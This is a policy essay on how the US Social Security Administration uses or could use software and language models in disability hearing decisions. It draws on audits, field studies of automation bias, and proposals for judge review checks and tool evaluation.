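The appeals office began a voluntary pilot of Insight in January 2017 and opened it to all its analysts that August. Hearing offices began using it at five sites in September 2017, and every decision writer had access a year later. By early 2019, SSA had spent more than $3.4 million on Insight.

The main figures come from *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies*, a 2019 audit by SSA's inspector general that includes the agency's internal results. One internal study covered about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which all appeals analysts could use Insight.

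| Measure | Analysts using Insight | Analysts not using it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases sent back to the analyst for quality problems | 12.6% | 21.5% |

Users also took 4.7 fewer days per case. These are good results, and the drop in returned work is large. But analysts chose whether to use Insight, and those who did may already have been more careful or more comfortable with software. Recording more errors is not clearly an improvement either, because analysts may have accepted some flags that were wrong.

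A second study examined two of the flags and found that more than 86 percent of the alerts were correct. That figure, called precision, covers only the decisions that Insight flagged. Suppose 100 decisions contain a certain error and Insight flags 50 decisions, 43 of them correctly. Its precision would be 86 percent, but it would have missed 57 of the 100 errors.

The auditors also surveyed staff. Of the 274 respondents who had tried Insight, about three-quarters found it useful and 80 percent thought its flags were accurate. Among appeals staff, 75 said it made them faster and 15 said slower, but among hearing staff, only 7 said faster and 16 said slower. This is probably because, as one user explained, the feedback mostly arrives when the draft is finished, so acting on it means rewriting.

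SSA had promised that Insight would improve drafts at hearing offices and thereby reduce remands from the Appeals Council. The auditors could not tell whether it had, because SSA tracked how often people used the program and which flags it raised, but did not compare decisions written with and without it. By February 2019, SSA was saying that Insight could not guarantee fewer remands.

A simpler problem with the plan was that SSA rolled Insight out at the hearing level for fully favourable decisions, and claimants who win everything have no reason to appeal. The Appeals Council does review some approvals before SSA pays them, but it reviewed only 1.6 percent of them in fiscal 2014 and 2015. Even a perfect program would hardly have changed the number of remands. The decisions that mattered for remands were denials like Dunn's, and SSA put off requiring Insight for those.

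The rollout could have been a decent experiment because five offices had the tool months before most others. SSA could have used it on denials in those offices and compared later remands with those from similar offices that did not have it yet. Glaze and colleagues, who admire Insight and consider its developers' approach a model for government, also say formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy and remands are limited.

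### Why courts send cases back

In a 2016 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, the law professors Jonah Gelbach and David Marcus estimated that federal courts return about 45 percent of the denials they review, with wide differences between districts. The study predates Insight's release.

Courts usually send a case back because the judge's explanation has a gap. The judge may have rejected a doctor's opinion without saying why, discounted the claimant's pain with a stock phrase, or found a mental limitation and then left it out of the residual functional capacity (RFC) assessment. The court sends such a case back because it cannot tell from the decision whether the judge had a good reason, not because it has found the claimant disabled.

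This makes the remand rate a poor measure of whether SSA gets claims right. It depends partly on which claimants appeal and how strict the reviewers are, and it reflects the quality of the writing as well as the findings. That was a minor problem for Insight, but it is a serious one for a program that writes decisions. Suppose courts would remand 45 of 100 denials, 30 of them only because a reason is missing. A language model that fills in a plausible reason each time could reduce remands to 15, and SSA would report a great improvement in quality even though no one had looked at the evidence again.

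### The language models SSA staff have now

SSA does not appear to have announced a language model that drafts hearing decisions, but it has given its employees two chatbots that could help with parts of that work.

SSA introduced a staff chatbot, the Agency Support Companion, in April 2025. Staff were told it was for creating and summarising content, research and help with coding, according to Government Executive's *SSA is rolling out a new chatbot for employees* (2025). They had to watch a four-minute video before using it. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model with no extra training on SSA's data, according to a news report quoted in a blog post, *Chatbot For SSA Employees* (2025). None of the stated uses is specific to disability decisions, but decision writers may be tempted to use the chatbot for drafting.

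The Policy Assistant Tool followed in May 2026. Federal News Network, quoted in *National Hearing Centers To Close* (2026), described it as a chatbot to help employees find information faster when they assist the public. A month later, in a talk that MeriTalk reported, SSA's chief AI officer, Brian Peltier, explained how an internal policy chatbot works. He did not name the chatbot, but it is probably the same tool.

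The tool uses a method called retrieval-augmented generation. SSA loads its policy documents into a database that stores each passage as a list of numbers representing its meaning. When an employee asks a question, the tool finds the passages closest in meaning and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer with links to the originals. Peltier said use of the tool had "exploded". Before it existed, employees sometimes gave up on SSA's own search and used Google.

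This could be very helpful to a decision writer. If the writer asks how to treat Dr Hale's opinion, the tool might return the outdated rule that favours treating doctors, but the writer can follow the link and check the date. Somebody else at SSA can also usually confirm the answer to a policy question.

SSA has also made the chatbot available to its other applications through a programming interface, so it could build the chatbot into the decision template with fairly little work. The chatbot could then check a draft against policy as Insight does, but with far more than thirty kinds of check, and offer to write the next paragraph.

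### Shorter decisions for people who win

In October 2026, SSA began sending short notices to some successful claimants. Its announcement, as reported in Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Redesigns Fully Favorable Disability Hearing Decisions* (2026), did not specify which decisions the change covers. There is no sign that a language model writes the notices.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) has long issued short approvals. A judge can announce some approvals at the hearing, and SSA's *Administrative Law Judge Oral (Bench) Decisions* (2025) describes these as abbreviated decisions. Before the 2019 audit, SSA had also shortened its template for fully favourable decisions to focus writers on the key points.

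Favourable decisions look the safest for SSA to draft by machine, because the claimant has won, the statute requires no statement of reasons, and a clumsy sentence does no harm. The risk comes when SSA later reviews people on benefits, since it generally has to show that their condition has improved since the last favourable decision. If Dunn had won, a reviewer in 2029 would need to know what she could do in 2026. A worksheet that records "stand: 2 hours, sit: 4 hours" and the evidence for each would work well. But if the judge had approved her on a general impression and a program had then filled in the hours, the reviewer would be comparing her condition in 2029 with the program's guess about 2026.

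### Reasons written after the outcome

In the earlier example, the judge wrote only "Orr persuasive, Hale not". A language model with access to Dunn's file could write a justification within seconds, without being told the judge's reasons. It could say that Dr Hale's opinion has little persuasive value because he explained it in a single line and because it conflicts with 31 clinic notes of a normal gait, and it could cite the right exhibit for each point. The paragraph would cover supportability and consistency, as the regulation requires, and the judge might well think it sounded right.

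The judge may never have considered either point, and may have preferred Dr Orr because his report was typed. Nobody reading the decision could tell. The 31 notes, which all come from one examination, would now appear in a signed decision as evidence against her.

An error is easier to contain when a model flags problems in a draft than when it writes the reasoning. A false flag wastes a few minutes of the writer's time, and a missed one leaves the draft no worse than it was. In both cases, the writer still has to produce a reason. If nobody weighed Dr Hale's opinion, the paragraph about him will often be thin or missing. Appeals Council analysts look for that gap, and courts send cases back to have it filled. A model that always produces a full paragraph removes this sign that nobody weighed the opinion.

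Human writers who get poor instructions and have a deadline may well invent a respectable reason too. SSA's rules forbid delegation, which suggests that it has happened. But a good writer looking for a reason to reject Dr Hale's opinion has to read his chart, and may find page 612. The writer can then call the judge and say that the evidence points the other way. A model could be set up to give the same warning, but if SSA asks it only for a draft that supports the denial, it will probably write one.

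An older version of SSA's hearings manual, *Use of Language Supplied by Claimants and Representatives*, let judges adopt reasons written by a claimant's lawyer, as long as the findings were the product of the judge's "conscientious and independent judgment". The same standard should apply to a draft written by a model. But the rule covered only fully favourable decisions, so the claimant lost nothing if the judge was careless. For a denial, SSA would need some way to check that the judge had met the standard, because the draft itself cannot show this.

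The judge's instructions can help show which reasons in a draft decision came from the judge. SSA no longer accepts handwritten instructions, so for each case it should have a typed record of what the judge had decided before the draft was written. Software could compare the two and mark every reason in the draft that does not appear in the instructions. In the Dunn case, it would mark both criticisms of Dr Hale. The judge would have to consider each marked reason and either adopt it or strike it out, which takes longer than signing the draft. This check works only if a person wrote the instructions, because if a model also proposed them, they would match the draft and the software would mark nothing.

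A better design would stop the model from supplying a reason the judge didn't give. The draft could instead read "No reason given for rejecting Dr Hale's opinion" and go back to the judge. That would annoy judges and make it harder for SSA to meet its targets for completed cases. The model could still set out the procedural history, describe the medical evidence in order, and change "ambulates independently" to "walks without help", since SSA wants its decisions in language that a claimant can understand.

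SSA also bans unapproved boilerplate from the reasons in a decision. A reviewer can usually recognise it because the same sentence appears in many decisions, but a language model can word the same empty reason differently each time. To catch that, SSA would have to compare the reasoning across a judge's decisions, for instance by checking how often the only ground for rejecting a doctor's opinion is some version of "inconsistent with a normal gait".

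### The Veterans Affairs death claims

The incomplete decisions and letters at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) came from a program that can decide a claim without human involvement. When a veteran dies of a condition linked to military service, survivors can claim a monthly payment. Since May 2020, VA software has scanned the death certificate and application, extracted the data and applied fixed rules. If a claim meets all the rules, the program grants it, writes the decision and letter, and authorises the payment, while employees handle the claims that don't.

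The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) used two samples of 80 grants each to estimate error rates for about 8,100 grants. The program usually reached the right result, but at least 2 percent of the grants led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million over a year. In one case described by the public radio station WFDD (2026), the program granted a claim because the veteran had service-connected hypertension, but the death certificate listed pulmonary hypertension, a different disease.

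The written explanations were much worse. At least 8,000 of the 8,100 cases had a decision or letter that did not meet the legal requirements for documenting evidence. Most of the decisions listed only the death certificate, even when the program might have used other documents, such as proof that the claimant was the surviving spouse. In at least 7,000 cases, the notice left out the favourable findings. Those findings bind VA in later decisions unless it has strong grounds to overturn them, so a widow who does not know about them could prove the same fact twice without needing to.

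VA had known about part of this since April 2020, when an analyst reported that the program listed only the death certificate. VA closed the report within the month without changing anything. Its quality checks did not catch the problem afterwards because the checklist for automated claims mainly covered whether the program had extracted the right data, followed its rules and reached the right outcome. The checklist for claims decided by employees also covered the evidence summary. After the inspectors raised their concerns in March 2025, VA dropped its requirement that all survivors' decisions include a long explanation. The inspectors accepted that short explanations are often enough, but pointed out that the program cannot identify cases that need a longer one.

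These VA decisions were approvals made by fixed rules, on claims far simpler than Dunn's. The comparison with a language model is still useful because the VA program left out the same thing nearly every time, so anyone who read a handful of letters would have noticed. A language model told to list the favourable findings would produce a list for every claimant, but some lists might include a finding that nobody had made. An inspector would have to check the evidence in each case to find those lists.

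### Invented citations

Courts have mostly dealt with AI-written text when it cited cases that do not exist. Social Security lawyers have filed such citations too. In *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security* (2025), a federal magistrate judge in Arizona found that most of the case citations in a claimant's brief were invented, misleading or unsupportive, and removed the lawyer from the case. The claimant, who had done nothing wrong, had to continue with a damaged appeal.

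Judges' offices have made similar mistakes. In October 2025 two federal district judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, acknowledged that their staff had used AI in preparing rulings that the judges later withdrew because of errors. Neither ruling concerned Social Security. Both judges said the drafts had gone out without their chambers' usual review.

A claimant who suspected that a model had drafted an ALJ's decision would find it harder to win on that ground. Hearing decisions rely much more on SSA's regulations and rulings than on court cases, and SSA tells judges to leave case law out of their instructions unless a special ruling applies. The claimant could therefore seldom point to a fake case. The court would ask whether substantial evidence supports the decision's stated reasons, whoever or whatever wrote them.

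The more likely error in an SSA draft is a citation to the wrong page of the medical file. Software can catch some of these errors by checking that the cited exhibit exists and contains the quoted words. It will have more trouble with a sentence such as "the claimant can stand for six hours a day, because 31 treatment notes record a normal gait". All 31 citations would pass the check, even though none of the notes records how long the claimant can stand.

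## What a judge's review has to include

Suppose a program proposes that Carol Dunn can stand for six hours a day and cites 31 notes of a normal gait. One judge reads the proposal, thinks it sounds right and signs a decision that adopts it. Another judge opens the notes, sees that they all come from one examination, finds page 612, and still concludes from Dr Orr's measurements that Dunn can stand for six hours. Only the second judge has done a review, even though the two decisions could be worded identically.

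A review is more than a signature if the judge would probably have noticed and changed a bad proposal. Nobody can tell this from the finished decision. Asking the judge doesn't help much, because a judge who skimmed the proposal may sincerely believe that he or she weighed the evidence. SSA can find out only by looking at what judges did in cases where the software got something wrong.

*Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the UK public sector, describes a near miss of this kind. A social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary described something completely different. She caught the error by reading the summary. If she hadn't, according to the study, her client might not have received the right care plan.

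### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems that the software did not flag (errors of omission). A judge makes an error of commission by adopting the six hours because the program proposed them, if the figure is wrong, and an error of omission by never looking for page 612 because the program did not list it.

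Laziness only partly explains why a judge might accept a tool's proposals too readily. A judge who has checked 200 proposals and found them all sound also has a decent reason to trust the next one. The National Academy of Social Insurance task force warns that this bias may not be a serious concern while a tool is new and staff are still testing it, but may weaken their vigilance later. A short pilot could therefore miss the problem.

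### What happens when people check an AI's advice

One of the experiments closest to SSA's work concerns food stamps. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits a 45-question test on the program's rules. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong.

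Caseworkers answered 49 percent of questions correctly on their own and 76 percent with the best chatbots. But on questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, seeing it lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, from 38 percent. On the four easy questions in that group, accuracy fell from 75 percent to about 30. With so few questions, the size of that drop is uncertain, but the caseworkers clearly gave up answers they would have got right alone. They also had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was, with a correlation of 0.04 between its actual accuracy and their estimate.

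These caseworkers help people apply for benefits and do not decide claims. The researchers also asked them not to look anything up, so they could not check a suggestion, whereas a judge has the file to check it against.

People do better with AI recommendations they can check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed debt cases in which the defendant had not responded. Students who also saw AI recommendations that quoted the court file were 6 percent more accurate on the average legal requirement than students without AI, and 26 percent faster. The gains were largest where a student had to search many pages for a fact. For instance, errors in checking the balance of the debt fell by 62 percent. The students with AI caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided.

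That result is encouraging for the checklist parts of a disability claim, such as whether the file contains a scan from the right months. It is weaker evidence about the RFC, which requires judgments such as how long a claimant can sit, because none of the students had to make that kind of judgment about a debtor.

A citation can also make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent.

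In 48 decisions, the doctor's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Doctors gave up the right answer in 2 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, and in 15 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The difference is large, though the numbers are small. The 31 notes in Dunn's file could have the same effect, because they are real notes in the record and seem to support the six hours.

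Experts are not immune, though they often do better than other people:

- In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI advice and reversed their first judgement to follow it 67 times. In 38 of those cases, they had been right the first time. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.
- *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public on easy items where the AI's advice was wrong. It estimated that about 8 percent of the cadets' answers followed the bad advice, against 18 percent for the public.
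- NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors still scored significantly lower than those who got clean ones.

Most of the evidence on judges concerns risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of that research, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, so judges evidently do not just follow the scores. But a judge can easily ignore a score, while one who disagrees with a drafted finding has to write a replacement.

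The Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT gives a better idea of how judges use a language model. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) analyzed the chat logs and found that in about a fifth of prompts, judges handed over substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little input from the judge. The researchers cannot yet say how often higher courts will reverse these judges, because appeals in Pakistan take years.

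### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green (2021), a professor at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid decisions made by software alone, some require that an official be free to override the software, and some require that the official's involvement be "meaningful". Green argues that the policies share two flaws.

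People generally cannot do what policies requiring human review ask of them. They follow bad advice from software and override good advice, and neither an explanation from the software nor a rule calling for "meaningful" review reliably fixes this. They also lack time, a point Green made again about the people who review automated bans of Gmail accounts, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

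The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that a promise of human oversight makes people accept a tool they would not accept on its own. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. If SSA bought a program that estimated RFCs badly, it could answer every critic by saying that a judge decides each case. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports a similar assurance from officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs. It also reports a complaint from Representative Nikki Budzinski that, according to some employees, the department's tools produce incorrect information, and keeping human processors does not make that information correct.

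Green would instead make the agency responsible. Before adopting the tool, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve both through a democratic process.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In most of the nine, the participants were online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing something unlike their real job. The three that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker bias, and the four that found none also used experts on suitable tasks. An SSA judge deciding a real claim is more like the experts in these last seven studies.

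There is also strong evidence from the field that people can oversee algorithms well. *Better Together?* (2025) describes an experiment with 4,681 reports to child protection services, in which some teams could consult an algorithm when choosing which families to investigate. Access to the algorithm appears to have reduced harm to children, and it halved disparities in harm by race, gender and income. However, a wrong choice about whom to investigate is easier to correct than a wrongful denial of benefits.

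These studies weaken Green's first point more than his second. They show that some people can oversee some tools, which is the kind of evidence he asks agencies for. SSA would need the same evidence for its own judges and tool. The law requires a person to decide at a disability hearing, so Green's remedy cannot replace the judge, but SSA could adopt it as an extra condition.

### How much time a judge has

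In 2024, 1,121 judges issued about 425,000 decisions, about 380 each. Ortis says that judges now complete nearly 20 percent more cases a day. If that gain held for a full year, the number of decisions per judge would rise from 380 to about 455.

A full-time federal employee works roughly 1,800 hours a year after holidays and leave. Suppose the hearing, the instructions to the decision writer and the corrections to the draft take two hours per case, and the judge spends the rest of the time reading.

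| | 2024 pace | 20 percent more cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per judge per year | 380 | 455 |
| Hours per case | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Hours left for reading | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Seconds per page in a 1,000-page file | 10 | 7 |

At a minute a page, reading the file would take nearly 17 hours. At the faster pace, hours per case fall by about a sixth, but reading time falls by more than a quarter because the hearing takes as long as before.

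These averages make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because many files are shorter, some cases need no hearing, and an experienced judge skips billing forms and repeated pages. If software correctly removed 500 duplicates from Dunn's file, the judge would have 14 seconds for each remaining page. Still, no judge working at this pace reads every page of a long file closely, with or without AI.

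The default judgment study of a Los Angeles court shows that people can miss serious defects when they review quickly. The court's research attorneys spend an average of four minutes checking a file of about 55 pages against more than a dozen requirements. Worledge and colleagues took a random sample of 92 requests for judgment that the court had granted and found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

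Software could give SSA's judges time for a proper review. If a program found the forty pages in a file about the claimant's ability to stand and sit, a judge with two hours could spend three minutes on each. But the judge would not have time to read those pages if SSA used the time saved to assign more cases.

### Five ways to review a proposal

SSA could build any of the following checks into its hearing software. The times are rough estimates for a case like Dunn's.

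| Check | Would it find page 612 if the program missed it? | Judge time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge records a view before seeing the proposal | Only if the judge's own reading turned it up | Two hours, mostly reading the judge should do anyway |
| Judge opens every cited page | No | 40 minutes for 40 pages |
| Judge gives reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing | Probably not | 10 minutes |
| Second judge decides a sample of cases blind | Quite possibly, in the cases sampled | Four hours per sampled case |
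| SSA watches how often judges change proposals | No | None |

**Forming a view first.** After the hearing, the judge would type in how long Dunn can sit and stand, with the main reasons, before seeing the program's answer. *Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. Some over-reliance remains, because the doctors who gave up right answers for wrong ones had also answered first. The order may also matter less than expected. A 2026 trial by Everett and others, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

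Recording the judge's first view may be more valuable than having the judge form it before seeing the program's proposal. If the judge wrote "four hours" and changed it to six after seeing the proposal, the Appeals Council could ask which page changed the judge's mind. That only works if the first view is the judge's own, because a judge who has read only an AI summary of the file has already seen much of the program's answer.

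The judge has to open every cited page to catch invented quotations and wrong dates, and to notice that the 31 notes rest on a single examination. SSA's software could block a finding until the judge has opened those pages, although its log would not show whether the judge had read them.

A judge who checks only the cited pages will miss any evidence on the others. The National Academy of Social Insurance task force describes a version of this danger: if a tool points out only the evidence for approving a claim, an examiner may treat a short list as a reason to deny it. Reading ten random pages from a 1,000-page file would not help much, since there would be only a 1% chance of including page 612. It would be better to show the program's list to Dunn's lawyer before the decision and ask what is missing. If a claimant has no lawyer, the judge should read all of the treating doctor's notes.

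A judge has to give reasons for accepting a proposed finding as well as for rejecting one. If SSA asked for reasons only when a judge rejected a proposal, accepting it would be the quickest way to finish a case. The most useful question to ask the judge is what evidence in the file counts most strongly against the finding. An answer such as "Page 612 says one hour, but Dr Hale wrote it during a flare-up" would show that the judge had looked at the evidence. The judge has to write the answer without help from the software, because a language model could produce a sentence like that for any file.

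**Blind second decisions.** A second judge would decide a random sample of cases from the file and the hearing recording, without seeing the program's proposal or the first decision. One disagreement would prove little, because careful judges can reach different decisions. But if, in most disagreements, the judge who used the program found the claimant more able to work, the program would be a likely cause.

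Doing this for 1 percent of 425,000 decisions would take about 17,000 hours a year, the work of nine or ten judges, or about 1 percent of SSA's judges. It is probably the best value of the five. SSA should compare the results before the first decisions take effect, so that Dunn could benefit if hers were in the sample.

**Watching override rates.** If the program misjudges claimants' ability to stand in 10 of every 100 cases and judges change its proposal in only one, they have let at least nine errors through. A low override rate could also mean that the program is rarely wrong, so SSA would need a separate estimate of its errors, which the blind decisions could help provide. But for a finding like the RFC, a rate near zero should always cause concern, because judges often disagree with one another about such findings and it would be odd if they almost always agreed with a program.

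A high override rate is not a sign of careful review either. When the chatbot in the food stamp experiment was right every time, caseworkers still got only 65 percent of the hard questions right, because they often rejected its answers. SSA should also avoid setting a target for the rate, since a judge could meet it by changing "six hours" to "five and a half". And if judges lose their protection against dismissal, some may worry about how SSA will use a record of how often they overrode the program.

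These checks work best together. Before the hearing, the judge in Dunn's case could use a search tool and a list of conflicts in the evidence, but would not see a proposed RFC. After the hearing, the judge would record a view of the RFC, then read the proposal, open the pages it cites and explain the result.

### What the hearing adds

A file contains only the information that somebody asked for when writing it. Page 612 records that Dunn must lie down, but not for how long or how often. The judge can ask Dunn at the hearing. If she says twenty minutes, three times a day, the vocational expert can testify about whether any employer would allow that.

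Dunn can also reveal that the file is incomplete or wrong. When the judge asks who has treated her, she may mention a counsellor whose notes never arrived. She may also say that the knee operation on page 340 belongs to another patient. A program can detect that the operation appears nowhere else in the file, but Dunn knows whether she had it.

The hearing is also her best chance to respond to what the software found. A judge who plans to rely on the 31 notes could tell her that they record a normal gait and ask what happens when she stands for longer than it takes to cross an examination room. If the software finds something only after the hearing, SSA should require the judge to hold another hearing, or at least write to her, before relying on it.

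A judge who has already seen a proposed residual functional capacity (RFC) assessment may ask questions that tend to confirm it. Hearings also favour claimants who explain themselves well, though a confident manner is poor evidence of how severe a condition such as back pain is. The conversation alone doesn't explain why so many claimants win at this level, because their files and health have often changed by then. The case for a hearing depends on what the judge's questions can uncover, and asking only whether the claimant has anything to add will uncover very little.

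A chatbot could probably ask Dunn some of these questions the week before her hearing and might find out about the counsellor, which would be useful preparation. It could not replace the hearing, where she can respond to the person who will decide her claim and that person has to deal with her answer.

### Who wants a person to decide, and why

SSA's instructions make the judge solely responsible for every finding, so the agency officially agrees that a person should decide. Its leaders want more software because claimants wait too long and the agency has fewer staff. The figures SSA chose to publicise in the letter from Ortis cover shorter waits and cases completed per day, but not how often the decisions were right.

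The judges' union objects when SSA moves cases from judges to other employees, mainly because those employees lack judges' independence. The same reasoning applies to a program that SSA buys, configures and can change overnight. It would presumably also apply to a judge who had to accept the program's proposals to keep up with the caseload. The union has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

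NOSSCR, an organisation of claimants' representatives, calls AI "time saving" in its *Task Force Report on AI, Emerging Tech, and Disability Benefits* (2025). It expects SSA to use more AI but wants guardrails to protect claimants. Claimants wait years for a hearing, so they benefit from faster decisions, but they are also harmed if a fast decision wrongly denies their claim.

The National Academy of Social Insurance task force, which a NOSSCR representative co-chaired, takes the firmest position. It would let SSA automate some routine administrative steps, but says that AI should at most support human decisions on benefits and that SSA should never use it as the final authority for a denial. It believes full automation would jeopardise claimants' rights. The task force also shares some of Green's doubts. It cites a federal standards agency's warning that people do not become adequate overseers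 "simply by virtue of being human", and asks SSA to check that staff still use independent judgement.

It also says SSA should spend any time saved by automation on people whose claims lack evidence, such as those without health insurance or a nearby doctor. In its budget plans, SSA instead aims to complete more hearings for each year of staff time. SSA and the task force both officially want a judge to decide Dunn's claim, but the judge would have less time to do it under SSA's plan.

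## Testing a tool before and after it is used

Before SSA gives judges a program that proposes how long claimants like Carol Dunn can stand, it should find out how often the program is wrong. That requires a set of claims with known right answers. Developers of software that looks for tumours on scans can compare its results with biopsies, but SSA has only its own past decisions and no independent record of which claimants were truly disabled.

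Decisions on disability claims are hard to check because the Social Security Administration's policies and the medical evidence are both open to interpretation, as Glaze and colleagues explain. At a hearing on the Department of Veterans Affairs' use of AI, Sterling Thomas, chief scientist at Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), called for "solid, reliable, ground-truth data" before "pouring data science on the problem", according to FedScoop. For disability claims, people would have to create that data by deciding the claims again, and people who decide such claims often disagree.

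### How much decision makers disagree

Long after Mashaw's 1978 study of SSA's judges, some still granted 10 percent of their cases and others 90 percent, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025). SSA has since made judges more consistent, partly by analysing data on their decisions, but differences remain.

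Raw approval rates exaggerate the differences between judges, since judges in different cities see different claimants. *Social Security Disability* (GAO, 2017) adjusted for this using decisions from 2007 to 2015, and estimated that a typical claimant's chance of winning could still vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge.

A gap that large implies many mistakes. Suppose two judges decide the same 100 claims, and one allows 30 while the other allows 76. They must disagree about at least 46. If every claim has one right answer, one of them is wrong each time they disagree, so they average at least 23 mistakes each. Some files may support either answer, but SSA still has to pay the benefit or refuse it.

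Examiners at the state agencies differ too, and some are stricter than others with similar claims. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) used these differences in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* to estimate that about 23 percent of applicants were marginal, meaning the result could depend on which examiner got the file. If SSA had denied the marginal applicants it approved, about 28 more in every 100 of them would have worked. Denial would not have changed whether most of them worked, so later earnings don't show which decisions were right either.

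Final outcomes are also a poor standard for checking a tool's answers. *The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Labor Supply* (French and Song, 2014) found that more than 60 percent of people whom a judge turned down got benefits within ten years. Some had become sicker in the meantime and others had probably been wrongly denied, but the outcome alone doesn't distinguish the two groups.

SSA's own quality reviews generally find that state agencies' approvals are accurate. But the National Academy of Social Insurance task force points out that the reviewers work from the file the examiner put together. If the examiner never obtained the notes from Dunn's counsellor, the reviewer doesn't see them either.

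### A perfect tool that scores 80 percent

Suppose SSA tests a program on 1,000 past claims, and 200 of the past decisions were wrong. A perfect program would disagree with SSA about exactly those 200 claims, so SSA would measure its accuracy as 80 percent. Another program that had learned to repeat all of SSA's mistakes would score 100 percent, so SSA would buy it instead of the perfect program, even though it would be right only 80 percent of the time.

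For a yes-or-no decision, the measured score depends on the program's true accuracy, *a*, and the share of past decisions that are wrong, *e*:

measured score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The last term counts cases where the program and the past decision agree because both are wrong. If the program's true accuracy is 90 percent and 20 percent of the labels are wrong, the score is 0.72 + 0.02, or 74 percent. The formula assumes that the program's mistakes are independent of SSA's. A program trained on SSA's decisions will repeat some of SSA's mistakes, so its score will be higher than the formula gives for its true accuracy.

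The 20 percent figure is invented but may not be far off. In *How Large Are the Classification Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process?*, Benítez-Silva, Buchinsky and Rust (2004) compared SSA's final decisions with older applicants' survey answers about their own health. They estimated that about 20 percent of the people SSA approved were not disabled, and that about 60 percent of those it denied were disabled. These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that applicants don't systematically overstate or understate their disability in the survey.

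SSA could roughly estimate its own error rate by having two adjudicators decide the same files separately. If each is wrong 20 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32 percent, of the files. SSA could measure the disagreement and work backwards to the error rate. Mistakes that both adjudicators make would not show up as disagreements, so the true error rate is probably higher than this method suggests.

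Three adjudicators would give SSA a better answer key. If each is right 80 percent of the time, all three will agree on about 52 percent of files, and their shared answer will be right in more than 98 percent of those. But the files they agree on tend to be the easy ones. A program could do very well on them and still be useless for Dunn, whose file would probably split the panel. SSA should report results for split files separately and check whether the program at least identifies them as close.

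### Letting software approve claims but never deny them

Even if SSA knew all the right answers, an accuracy figure would not settle how to use a program. If 380 of 1,000 first claims merit approval, a program that correctly decides 90 percent of both the valid and the invalid claims would wrongly deny 38 people and wrongly approve 62. SSA processed 2.3 million claims in fiscal 2025, according to the Washington Examiner. At the same rates, that would mean about 87,000 wrongful denials and 143,000 wrongful approvals a year.

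Under one proposal, the program would approve some claims on its own and send the rest to an examiner, so that software never denies anyone. The table compares this with the alternatives, assuming that examiners decide 80 percent of the claims in each group correctly and that their mistakes are independent of the program's.

| Who decides | Wrongly denied | Wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners alone | 76 | 124 |
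| Program alone | 38 | 62 |
| Program approves 404, examiners decide the other 596 | 8 | 174 |
| Program approves only the 150 clearest (3 of them wrongly), examiners decide the other 850 | 47 | 126 |

Under the proposal, far fewer people miss out on benefits they should get, but more people get benefits they should not, because each weak claim has two chances of approval. The proposal leads to 50 more wrongful approvals per 1,000 claims than examiners alone. At around $270,000 each in lifetime benefits, those 50 would cost about $13.5 million, not counting Medicare. They would also be hard to reverse, because SSA generally has to show that a person's health has improved before it can stop paying, and someone who was never disabled may not have improved.

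Restricting the program to the clearest claims nearly eliminates that drawback. The drop in wrongful denials from 76 to 47 is less certain. If examiners already approve all the clear claims, their 76 wrongful denials are all among the harder ones, and the program only saves them time. That would still be worthwhile if SSA let them spend the time on the harder claims.

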